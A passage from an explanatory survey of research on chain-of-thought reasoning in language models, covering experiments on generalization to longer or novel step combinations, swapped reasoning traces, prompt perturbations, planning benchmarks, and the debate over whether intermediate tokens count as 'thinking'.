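*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, November 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar task. It used strings built from six Greek letters and five operations: reverse the string, replace each letter with its partner in a fixed pair, double each letter, remove consecutive duplicates, and move the first letter to the end. Starting from αβγ, reversing gives γβα, replacing each letter with its partner then gives δαβ, and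 moving the first letter to the end gives αβδ. Each written step recorded the input, the output and the operations still to come.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, each on one of three training sets. The first contained only one-step problems, the second only three-step problems, and the third a mix of three- and five-step problems. Each set contained about 5,000 steps in total, so the sets with longer problems had fewer of them. The researchers also trained control models on the same problems with only the final answers.

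| Training problems | Written steps | 3-step test | 5-step test | 7-step test | 9-step test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three and five steps | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| One step | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Three steps | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three and five steps | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

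A model that had never trained on more than three operations in a row solved almost four-fifths of the nine-step problems when it wrote out the steps, and one in twenty when it did not. These scores come from prompts that included one worked example. Without that example, the three-step model's accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 88.9% to 82.5%, so the example helped but does not account for the result.

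In a second experiment, one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a multi-step chain. On nine-step problems, models with written steps scored between 66.7% (when the operation was doubling) and 87.1% (when it was reversal). The corresponding controls scored 3.4% and 5.5%. If the test drew operations evenly, about 13% of nine-step problems would not include the operation, which is too few to explain the scores. About half of three-step problems would not include it, so the high scores there (93.6% and above) are weaker evidence of generalisation.

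Liang and colleagues explain the transfer with a theorem. Suppose a problem takes $T$ steps, each step adds $k$ tokens, and one predictor handles them all. If $R_i$ is the expected loss on step $i$ when the text before it is correct, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on a token, then the loss on the final answer satisfies

$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i.$$

This bound depends only on how well the model performs the individual steps, even if the whole problem is new. Zhao and colleagues' bound compares whole problems, so it gives no information when the combination of steps is new. The two bounds are compatible, and the step-level bound explains how a model can still succeed in those cases.

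However, writing steps reduced the problem of unfamiliar length without removing it. If the three-step model had kept the same error rate, its 99.3% on three-step problems would have become about 98% on nine-step ones, but it scored 79.3%. For the model trained on single steps, the same calculation gives 77%, but it scored 22.3%. Individual steps evidently became less reliable in longer problems, probably because they were not entirely familiar. The list of remaining operations was longer than any in training, and repeated doubling produced longer strings.

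The team also tested the approach on GSM8K, the set of school math problems. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions raised its accuracy from 64.4% to 79.2%, while fine-tuning on answers alone lowered it to 19.4%. Results changed little when they chose training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer. But the training problems came from a closely related collection, so this was a much easier test of generalisation than the one with Greek letters.

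### Why the two results differ

Liang and colleagues started from a pretrained model, while most DataAlchemy models were trained from scratch. Small models trained this way may not represent large pretrained ones, which have already seen millions of procedures. Zhao and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. Across the sizes they tested, larger models learned new material faster but failed in the same cases. They also fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on DataAlchemy. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% of chains right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, neither could reliably solve problems with one or three steps, and the best score was 0.26%.

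So pretraining alone doesn't protect a model. But the two studies differed greatly in how much fine-tuning they did. Zhao and colleagues made 24,000 updates on batches of 128 examples, about three million examples counting repeats, all from a very narrow set of problems. Liang and colleagues trained their model on at most 5,000 examples, three times each. Heavy training on one template could override procedures that a pretrained model already had, which could explain why the larger models in DataAlchemy behaved like small ones.

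The training data also differed in variety. Liang and colleagues used five operations in three positions, which allows up to 125 sequences, so guessing the next operation from the previous one soon fails. DataAlchemy's main experiment had four possible pairs and held out at least one. Liang and colleagues' second experiment also included 4,000 one-step examples, which taught each operation separately from the combinations. Their three-step chains repeated the same kind of line three times, each time with a shorter list of remaining operations. A two-step DataAlchemy chain has one intermediate string and then the answer, so a model can fit the data perfectly by always writing one string before answering.

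Of these differences, the variety of combinations seems the most likely to matter for new combinations, because it removes the shortcut that the DataAlchemy models used. It cannot fully explain the results on length, since training on a single length was enough in one study and not in the other. Adding operations to DataAlchemy while leaving everything else unchanged would be a decisive test. Zhao and colleagues note that brittleness may take subtler forms in natural language, and that outsiders cannot measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data.

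### How the format of the steps affects transfer

If the form of the training data matters this much, changing only the form of the written steps should change how well a model generalises. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with FrozenLake, a game where a player crosses a grid to reach a treasure without falling into a hole. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 1,000 small maps, from 3×3 to 6×6, each time with a different kind of written steps.

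In the "description" format, the model discusses each move, for instance noting that a hole blocks the direct path up. In the "coordinates" format, it writes the current positions of the player, the treasure and the holes after each move. In another format, it follows A*, a standard search algorithm, and at every step writes out the lists of squares to explore and squares already explored. The following results are for models that received the map as coordinates. "Distant" means the treasure is farther from the player than in any training map.

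| Written steps | Familiar map sizes | Larger maps, distant treasure | Training and test maps all 10×10, distant treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 7% | 0% |
| Description | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Coordinates | 93% | 75% | 36% |
| Coordinates and description | 95% | 83% | 55% |
| A* with coordinates | 98% | 74% | 62% |

All five models did well on familiar maps. They differed greatly only on unfamiliar ones, where discussing each move in words hardly helped but recording the current position helped a great deal. This matches the equation experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, in which writing the current state made the difference. Liang and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. When they removed the input and the list of remaining operations from each step, average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems but hardly changed on three-step problems.

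Training on all the shortest routes for each map, instead of one, also helped. Accuracy for the combined format rose from 83% to 91% on larger maps and from 55% to 85% on the 10×10 maps. The training maps were the same, so the improvement came from more varied solutions.

Yet the models had not fully learned to search. On maps of familiar size, the A* model succeeded 46% of the time when the shortest route needed at least five turns, and only 10% of the time when it needed eight. A correct A* program finds a route however many turns it takes. Such maps can require a longer search, which may explain part of the drop, but the model did not run the algorithm reliably. Further training on 1,000 maps whose shortest route uses all four directions raised accuracy on larger maps of that kind from 17% to 55%.

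Neuhaus and colleagues repeated the experiment with three newer Qwen3.5 models. Before fine-tuning, the two-billion-parameter model solved 78% of the larger maps with distant treasures. After fine-tuning on coordinates and descriptions, it solved 50%. Fine-tuning on A* steps raised the score to 83%. This result bears directly on the fine-tuned models in DataAlchemy because it shows that training a pretrained model on narrow examples can reduce its ability to generalise. A failure after such training is therefore not a good measure of what the model could do before.

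The style of the correct solutions used in training also affects how well large pretrained models do ordinary mathematics. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to the same roughly 500,000 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, and kept only those with correct final answers. They then trained four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each collection. All four did better after training on the gpt-oss-120b solutions. Across five sets of competition-style problems, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 76.3% with the gpt-oss-120b solutions and 71.5% with the DeepSeek-R1-0528 solutions, while Llama3.1-8B averaged 50.5% and 29.5% respectively.

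The models reached a lower training loss on DeepSeek's solutions, so these were easier to imitate. But the solutions often jumped to a new idea without finishing the last one, and the models trained on them learned to do the same. Removing the solutions with the most frequent branching raised average accuracy by up to 3.6 points. The test problems were fairly similar to the training problems, so this is weaker evidence about strictly new tasks than the maps are. It does show that written reasoning can reach a correct answer and be easy for a model to fit, yet still not be useful to learn from.

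### Training on steps from the wrong problem

All of these experiments suggest that the content of the steps matters. An experiment at Arizona State University suggests that sometimes it does not. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find a path through 30×30 mazes. Before each solution, the training data contained a log of an A* search through that maze. The algorithm always explores next the square with the lowest value of

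$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to square $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left, here the number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal. The log has a line for each square that the algorithm adds to its list and another for each square it finishes with. Because the rules are exact, a program can check whether a log that the model writes is a valid search.

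Models trained on correct logs did much better than models trained on solutions alone, but they often produced a correct path after an invalid log. The researchers then swapped the logs between mazes, so that each maze came with the log of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched logs still wrote invalid logs, but they performed about as well as models trained on correct logs, and better on kinds of maze they had not trained on.

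The researchers also applied the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek-AI had used for R1-Zero. It made solutions more accurate but did not consistently make the logs more valid, and in some cases validity fell while accuracy rose. Log length also had little to do with how much computation a maze required, which counts against treating length as a measure of effort.

At least for these mazes, the gain cannot come from the model deriving its path from a valid search, since the log describes another maze. It is less clear what the log contributes. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) speculate that such tokens provide a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. The tokens may also give the network more positions to compute in, as the dots did for Pfau and colleagues. The model can also still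 work step by step while it writes the path, because the path is a sequence of moves.

The kind of log may explain why correct content helped so little here and so much on FrozenLake. Neuhaus and colleagues' A* format restated the full lists at every step. The maze logs recorded only changes, so a model would have to reconstruct the current list from many earlier lines. Nadgir and colleagues' models also did poorly with records of changes. If the correct logs were already hard to use, replacing them with irrelevant ones would do little harm. Swapping FrozenLake's full-state traces between maps would test this explanation, but no experiment has done so yet.

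Models can still learn from training data in which only some of the steps are wrong. When Liang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the steps in their three-step training data, the model still solved 90.7% of seven-step problems, about the same as with clean data. In a similar test on mathematics, damaging one step in half of the solutions lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 79.2% to 75.7%. Most of the steps in those data were correct, so a model could learn the right procedure and ignore the errors, whereas the swapped logs contained no right procedure to learn.

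The objection about small models applies to the maze experiment too, since these models were not trained on language. Valmeekam and colleagues reply that the same test is nearly impossible on a model like R1. Its reasoning can run for dozens of pages of ambiguous prose, and outsiders do not have the training data, so nobody can say precisely which steps are valid. This is a good reason to study small models first, but it is not evidence that large ones behave the same way. A model that learned from millions of human explanations might use words such as "therefore" differently from a model that has seen only mazes.

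### The argument over the word "thinking"

Kambhampati and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from results like these. They argue that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces" is wishful, has little concrete evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work. They accept that the tokens improve performance, but object to the further assumption that a person can read them as an account of how the model reached its solution. They prefer the neutral term "derivational trace".

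The best-known example Kambhampati and colleagues discuss is the "aha" moment highlighted in DeepSeek-AI's report on R1, in which the model wrote a phrase of sudden realisation partway through a problem. When a person says "aha", something in their mind has usually just changed, but according to Kambhampati and colleagues, the model's next forward pass differs from the one before only because the text contains one more token. They also object to treating longer text as greater effort. They point out that DeepSeek-AI trained the final R1 to stop mixing English and Chinese, which made its text easier to read but did not show that the text was a better guide to the model's computation.

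The fact that "aha" is just one more token does not prove that it has no effect on later steps. In the story about the lock, "unlocked" is also just one more token, yet the next step can depend on it entirely. The "aha" example does show that a human-sounding phrase is not evidence of a human-like event, and that researchers have to change a token or check it against known rules to find out what it does.

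The argument is also explicitly limited to what an end user can learn from the raw tokens. It does not cover research into how those tokens help the model, the summaries that companies show in place of the raw text, or an agent's tool calls and their results. It excludes tool calls and results because they have effects outside the model and so must have a definite meaning there.

*State over Tokens* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but looks for a better description of the tokens than "thoughts". It argues that any such description must account for the fact that the tokens are an important part of the process that produces the answer, that a reader can sometimes follow them as logical steps, and that they are not a faithful explanation of the computation. It proposes treating the tokens as state, roughly like a program's stored values. This fits the FrozenLake coordinates well, since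 a list of positions can be exactly what the next step needs without recording how the model chose the move. It fits the swapped maze logs less well, because those tokens are not a readable record of how far the search has got, whatever else they contribute.

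## Prompt comparisons on large models

Outside researchers cannot choose what a large commercial model trains on, but they can control its prompt. They can give one model the same questions with and without written steps, alter the worked examples, or alter the problems. The usual measure is the difference in accuracy,

$$\Delta = P(\text{direct wrong, steps right}) - P(\text{direct right, steps wrong}).$$

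The first term covers answers that the steps corrected, and the second covers answers that they made wrong. A difference near zero can mean that the steps changed almost no answers, or that they corrected about as many as they made wrong. Most published comparisons give only the difference.

### Changing the worked examples

Besides their tests with dots and with steps after the answer, Wei and colleagues tried worked examples that contained only an equation. These hardly helped on GSM8K, where the questions are hard to turn directly into an equation, but they did help on problems with one or two steps. The researchers also tried six other sets of examples: two in which co-authors independently rewrote the eight chains of thought, a terser set, and three drawn from GSM8K's training problems. All six did much better than direct answers, so the gain did not depend on one person's style.

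Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divided worked examples into symbols (such as numbers, names and dates), patterns (such as equations) and the text around them. They then changed one component at a time. These are results for the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model when they changed the symbols:

| Task | Direct answer | Ordinary examples | Placeholders | Unusual symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
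| Math word problems | 10.1% | 27.4% | 25.7% | 28.2% |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 71.1% | 93.7% | 92.1% | 79.7% |
| Working out dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 61.8% | 80.0% |

In the math examples, the placeholders were Greek letters, so Shawn started with α toys and got β more from each parent. The unusual symbols were decimals, such as 5.5 toys. One of the altered date examples gave 31 April as the day after 30 April. Rewording the text had only a modest effect, but deleting the symbols eliminated the gain. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps mainly show the model what to reproduce in its output and may not teach it how to solve a task.

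That conclusion is stronger than these swaps support. An example with α toys still shows which quantities to add. In most of the altered examples, the reasoning stayed correct because the question changed along with the steps.

To find out whether the logic itself mattered, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, wrote examples with bad logic and good answers. In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35. The invalid chain says that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35 to get 45, subtracts a 6 that comes from nowhere, and still arrives at 39. The researchers also kept the logic valid but scrambled the order of the steps, or used steps about a different problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

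| Worked examples | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% | 54.5% | 37.0% | 63.8% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% | 51.5% | 31.8% | 64.4% |
| Scrambled steps | 23.1% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 64.2% |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0% | 16.2% | 16.4% | 64.5% |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid examples preserve 80 to 90% of the performance, but that figure includes questions the model gets right without any reasoning steps. Invalid steps kept 73% of the gain over answers alone with text-davinci-002 and 92% with its successor. The loss with the older model was more than noise, since valid examples gave the better result on 134 of the 196 questions where the two kinds led to different results.

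When text-davinci-002 got the right answer after invalid examples, its own steps were almost always valid, so it had not copied the bad logic. It did copy other features. When the steps in the examples concerned a different problem, 15 of the 20 chains the researchers read were irrelevant to the question, and many of the model's chains turned to stock topics such as cats and dogs. This suggests that the examples mostly showed the model what kind of text to write, and that it could already do the arithmetic. It also explains how Kojima and colleagues could get much of the gain with a single sentence and no examples. The researchers altered only the steps in the prompt, so these results don't show that the validity of the model's own steps is unimportant.

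Later models depended even less on the examples. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on chains of thought for tasks like these, and no alteration to the examples significantly changed its performance. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT or GPT-4 on GSM8K. With those examples, ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5%.

Good examples can do harm with reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models that copy steps from an example because it shares words with the question. One example showed how to split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each sum to about 18. The question used the same digits but asked about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18. The illustration is weakened by the fact that this borrowed step was correct. A number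 that uses each of those digits once is divisible by 11 exactly when the two sums are equal. The model left out the other requirement for divisibility by 22, that the last digit be even.

### Gains on calculation and little elsewhere

The early experiments tested chain-of-thought prompting on tasks where it was already known to work. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked for tasks where it does not. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

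Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Scores rose by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K but changed little or not at all on questions about common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases in which the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. That filter is imperfect, since a response may contain an equals sign only because the model happened to calculate. StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, was one of the exceptions, with scores improving significantly for 10 of the 14 models.

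To find out why calculation benefits, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a plan, which was a Python program for a math problem or a set of logical formulas for a logic problem. It then either answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step. In a third version, an ordinary program ran the plan instead. Most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than from having one, especially in mathematics. Running the plan with an ordinary program usually gave the best results.

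In the lock puzzle, the plan is the rule that each toggle reverses the state. Even with this rule, a model can get the state wrong after several toggles, so the result fits both the theory about serial depth and Nadgir and colleagues' experiment with equations.

These findings about which tasks benefit from chain-of-thought prompting are partly out of date, because reasoning models write out steps without being told to. Prompt comparisons therefore do not show whether trained reasoning helps as little with common sense as prompted reasoning did.

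### Stacking blocks

If worked examples teach a model a general procedure, it should also solve larger problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this in Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples had 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

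| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21% | 10.3% |
| Examples that justify each action and give the new state | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Examples of a method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples of stacking from the table only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that only very specific prompts bring meaningful gains, and that pattern matching explains those gains better than learning a procedure does. Their results on this simple version only partly support the first claim, because the general method, which takes every stack apart and then builds the goal, came close to the narrow one with GPT-4 and beat it with Claude 3 Opus. The second claim has better support, because accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew taller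 than those in the examples, although the procedure is the same for 20 blocks as for three.

Similar limits appeared on other tasks. On the coin task, GPT-4 Turbo had perfect accuracy up to four flips and stayed above 90% until 31. But when it had to join the last letters of a list of words, writing out the steps stopped helping on longer lists. Its answers still contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

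On nested arithmetic with single digits, accuracy also collapsed as the expressions got longer. To rule out errors in individual calculations, the researchers gave the model all 118 possible one-step problems separately, and it solved every one. They inferred that the model had failed to learn the algorithm. However, a model that can do a step in isolation may still fail at it inside a long expression, where it must also find the right part to simplify and copy the rest correctly. Liang and colleagues' trained models showed a similar decline on long problems.

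Newer models have reversed the earlier findings on planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight planning domains and used a program to check every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planner, limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, solved 234. In Blocksworld, where tasks had up to 477 blocks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 tasks and the same planner solved 29.

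The prompt contained two worked examples, both from other domains, so the models could not have copied the Blocksworld procedure from them. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro often took every stack apart and then built the goal, the general method Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach. The method is well known, so the model may have learned it in training, but it still had to carry out the method correctly over hundreds of moves.

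The researchers also replaced every meaningful name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 231 tasks, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero. In its reasoning text, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but it never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group of four, so recognising a domain does not explain its performance with random names.

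This experiment compares generations of models rather than comparing written reasoning with direct answers. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in much more than its chain of thought, although Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning probably caused the jump. The results do show that the failures of 2024 were due to the models of that time, not to a limit on what a model can do with written steps.

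### Working out a rule from examples

In all of these tasks, the model has already learned the rules or is given them in the prompt. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks in which the rule is hidden. The prompt shows several inputs with their outputs, and the model must give the output for a new input. The inputs include grids of symbols, lists of numbers, and sentences to translate into an artificial language. Across 16 models and nine benchmarks, direct answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answers after a chain of thought, a relative difference of 20%. Direct answers beat more elaborate methods by wider margins, with a lead of 8.0 points over ReAct-style prompts and 9.6 over prompts for a tree of alternative thoughts.

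The gap was largest on grids and other symbolic tasks. These tasks require the model to discover a rule, whereas the symbolic tasks Sprague and colleagues used supplied one, which may explain why the results seem to contradict theirs. Zheng and colleagues tested the two abilities separately on two of the benchmarks and found that models were worse at stating the hidden rule than at applying the correct rule when given it. Written steps therefore seem to help models apply a rule but do little to help them discover one, at least in these models.

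A poor guess at the rule is only part of the explanation. The written steps also put more text between the examples and the answer. To measure this effect on its own, the researchers had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text grew longer. They then moved the model's own chain of thought in front of the examples and asked for a direct answer, which recovered much but not all of the loss. On two benchmarks, reciting irrelevant text lowered accuracy less than real reasoning did, so the content of the reasoning must have lowered it too.

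Models also gave many correct answers after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, a translation task, they answered 16.7% of the questions correctly after a chain of thought. They could both state the rule and apply it in only 5.3% of cases, so at least two-thirds of the correct answers must have come about some other way. Zheng and colleagues propose that an implicit process, like the one behind direct answers, often produces the correct answer when the rule stated in the chain is wrong. As evidence, they report that cases with a wrong stated rule but a correct direct answer were 3.6 times as common as the reverse on MiniSCAN, and 7.5 times as common on a task with lists of numbers. This is suggestive, but a correct direct answer in one run does not prove that the same process produced the chain-of-thought answer in another.

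Reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, averaged 26.5% with direct answers. R1 did better than V3 on visual puzzles converted to text and worse on a translation task. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 18.7%. Across the comparison, the reasoning models used about 40 times as many output tokens. They all date from early 2025 or before, so the result applies only to that generation.

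What the prompt asks the model to reason about can matter as much as whether it reasons. Moore and colleagues, whose small Llama model became more biased towards option C when it reasoned step by step, also had it evaluate each option in a separate chain. The general probability of each answer letter predicted 68% of the variation in the model's choices without written steps, 93% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and only 35% with separate chains, which also improved accuracy. An open instruction to think let the model settle early on one option, whereas the separate chains made it examine the others.

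### Familiar riddles with altered facts

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and alter the problem, as Fascendini and colleagues did when they removed the tricks from 30 well-known riddles. The change made models less accurate and people more accurate. In one riddle, a driver with broken headlights avoids a black dog in a town painted black, although the street lights are out. The trick is that it is daytime. In the altered version, it is night and the street lights work, so the driver can see the dog.

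In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as a trick when it wasn't one. They treated 82.7% of the originals and 49.7% of the altered versions as tricks. The drop was larger for people, from 63.3% to 11.6%. The models could also reproduce up to 43% of the original riddles almost word for word.

The human comparison is fairer for the altered riddles than for the originals. The researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but not from models that had memorised it, so a model's high score on the originals may reflect memory rather than the solving measured in people. Scores also depend on which answers count as correct, since some riddles have more than one defensible answer. When the researchers accepted only the standard answer, people got 36.7% of the originals right instead of 50.5%.

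Even on the altered versions, the conditions differed, because people had as much time as they wanted while the models had their thinking modes off. Running the same 60 questions with thinking modes on would show whether written reasoning corrects the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro already got 91% of all the questions right with its thinking mode off.

### Proofs of open problems

Copied steps and riddles answered from memory might suggest the much stronger claim that written reasoning only ever repeats training data. AI solutions to open mathematical problems are a good test of that claim, because no training text contained those solutions.

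One such problem concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polyhedron is the smallest number of edges that always suffices to walk from any corner to any other. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked, in the early days of linear programming, whether a polyhedron with $n$ flat sides in $d$ dimensions always has a diameter of at most $n-d$. A cube, for example, has six sides in three dimensions, and three edges are enough. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a counterexample with a diameter of $1.05(n-d)$. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ bounds the diameter of every polyhedron.

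On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its internal models. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, has checked the disproof. In the same week, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which solves the other big open problem in optimization. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the company's October release, lists 188 papers in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, and marks which groups of results have Lean proofs.

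The Hirsch result refutes the strong claim. The model could not have copied the disproof, because nobody had found one. It also could not have copied the experts' verdict, because Huiberts notes that some expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false. Lean would have rejected text that merely resembled a proof. If a proof had 500 steps and each had a 90% chance of being right, all of them would be right only about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. A system that gets feedback from a checker can repair its errors, but it still has to find steps that work.

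Models may still find new proofs by recombining methods from their training data. Human mathematicians also reuse known methods, so this weaker claim is not an objection to calling the result reasoning. One new proof is enough to refute a claim about all written reasoning, but a model that can produce such a proof might still answer an altered riddle from memory.

The proof reveals much less about what the chain of thought contributed. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing the work took, what it asked the model to do or how far people steered it. There is no matching run without written reasoning. The usual contrast between a chain of thought and a direct answer also does not apply, because a proof itself consists of steps. Even a model that began writing the proof at once would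 have each line available when it wrote the next. Lean certifies only that the finished proof is valid, and that proof need not resemble the text the model wrote while searching for it.

### Other explanations for a gain in accuracy

Ordinary prompt comparisons include a run without written steps, but a gain over that run can have several causes, including extra computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several versions of the prompt. The kind of computation would still differ, because written steps add serial depth that separate direct answers, run in parallel, do not.

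Written steps may also help by bringing a fact into the text. In one of Wei and colleagues' worked examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The chain of thought states that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than water, and concludes that it would float. The main difficulty is recalling the density, since the comparison is trivial. Wei and colleagues tested putting the steps after the answer partly to rule out this kind of explanation. But a fact that the model writes after its answer cannot affect that answer, so the test cannot separate recall from deduction.

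A clearer task format can also raise accuracy. In Kojima and colleagues' coin experiment, a plainer phrase for extracting the answer raised it. In Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's sorting task, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 80.0% when the worked examples used larger numbers, although the steps in those examples were no better. The larger numbers probably made it more obvious that the task was to sort.

All of these explanations predict higher accuracy with written steps, and so does the explanation that the model derives its answer from those steps. A bigger gain does not favour any one explanation. Changing one written step while keeping the question the same is more informative, because a model that relies on that step should change its answer to match.

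## Prompts that ask for causes and mechanisms

Researchers can ask a model to trace how one thing causes another, which is more specific than asking it to think step by step. This kind of prompt most directly expresses the hope that writing out steps makes the model work through a situation. The model will usually write about causes in response, but it is harder to tell whether its answer depends on what causes what or still on which events usually occur together.

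### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Suppose half the days in a city fall in the monsoon season. On monsoon days, umbrella sales are high 90% of the time and there is a traffic jam 80% of the time. On dry days, the figures are 10% and 20%. The season affects both sales and traffic, but within a season the two are independent.

The question "How likely is a jam on a day with high umbrella sales?" is about association. Nine in ten of those days are monsoon days, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. On days with low sales, the same calculation gives 0.26.

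How likely is a jam if a subsidy makes umbrella sales high every day? This question is about an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with the symbol $do$. High sales no longer indicate the season, so

$$P(\text{jam} \mid do(\text{high sales})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

which is how common jams were before the subsidy.

Suppose that yesterday umbrella sales were high and there was a traffic jam. Would there have been a jam if the umbrella shops had stayed closed? This is a counterfactual question, because it is about one particular day with a single thing changed. Umbrella sales do not affect traffic, so the jam would certainly still have happened.

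A model that has learned only how often umbrellas and traffic jams occur together could answer the first question correctly and get the other two wrong.

### A mechanistic template and a statistical one

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) puts both kinds of reasoning into prompts. Each problem gives two observations and two hypotheses about what happened in between, and the model must choose the more plausible hypothesis. For example, the observations might be that someone left a full glass bottle in a freezer and found it cracked in the morning.

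The mechanistic template instructed the model to trace each hypothesis through its physical, biological or logical steps and state every intermediate event. In the bottle example, the water cools, freezes, expands and breaks the glass. The statistical template instructed the model to reason from "statistical regularities and typical patterns rather than specific mechanisms", so it might consider how often bottles crack in freezers. Four other templates asked for a counterfactual test, a process of elimination, an analogy or a check on the order of events.

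For each of 150 problems, the researchers generated one chain of thought with each of six templates and recorded which template scored best. The mechanistic template scored best on 42 problems (28%), typically ones about physical and biological processes. The statistical template scored best on 30 (20%), typically ones about everyday patterns, and the counterfactual template on 33 (22%). If all six were equally good, each would score best on about 25 problems, so the mechanistic template was probably better than average. Its lead over the statistical template is small enough to be due to chance.

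In addition, a template's score combined the correctness of the answer with a small language model's ratings of the reasoning. One of those ratings measured how plausibly the stated mechanism connected the two observations, which favors templates that tell the model to state a mechanism.

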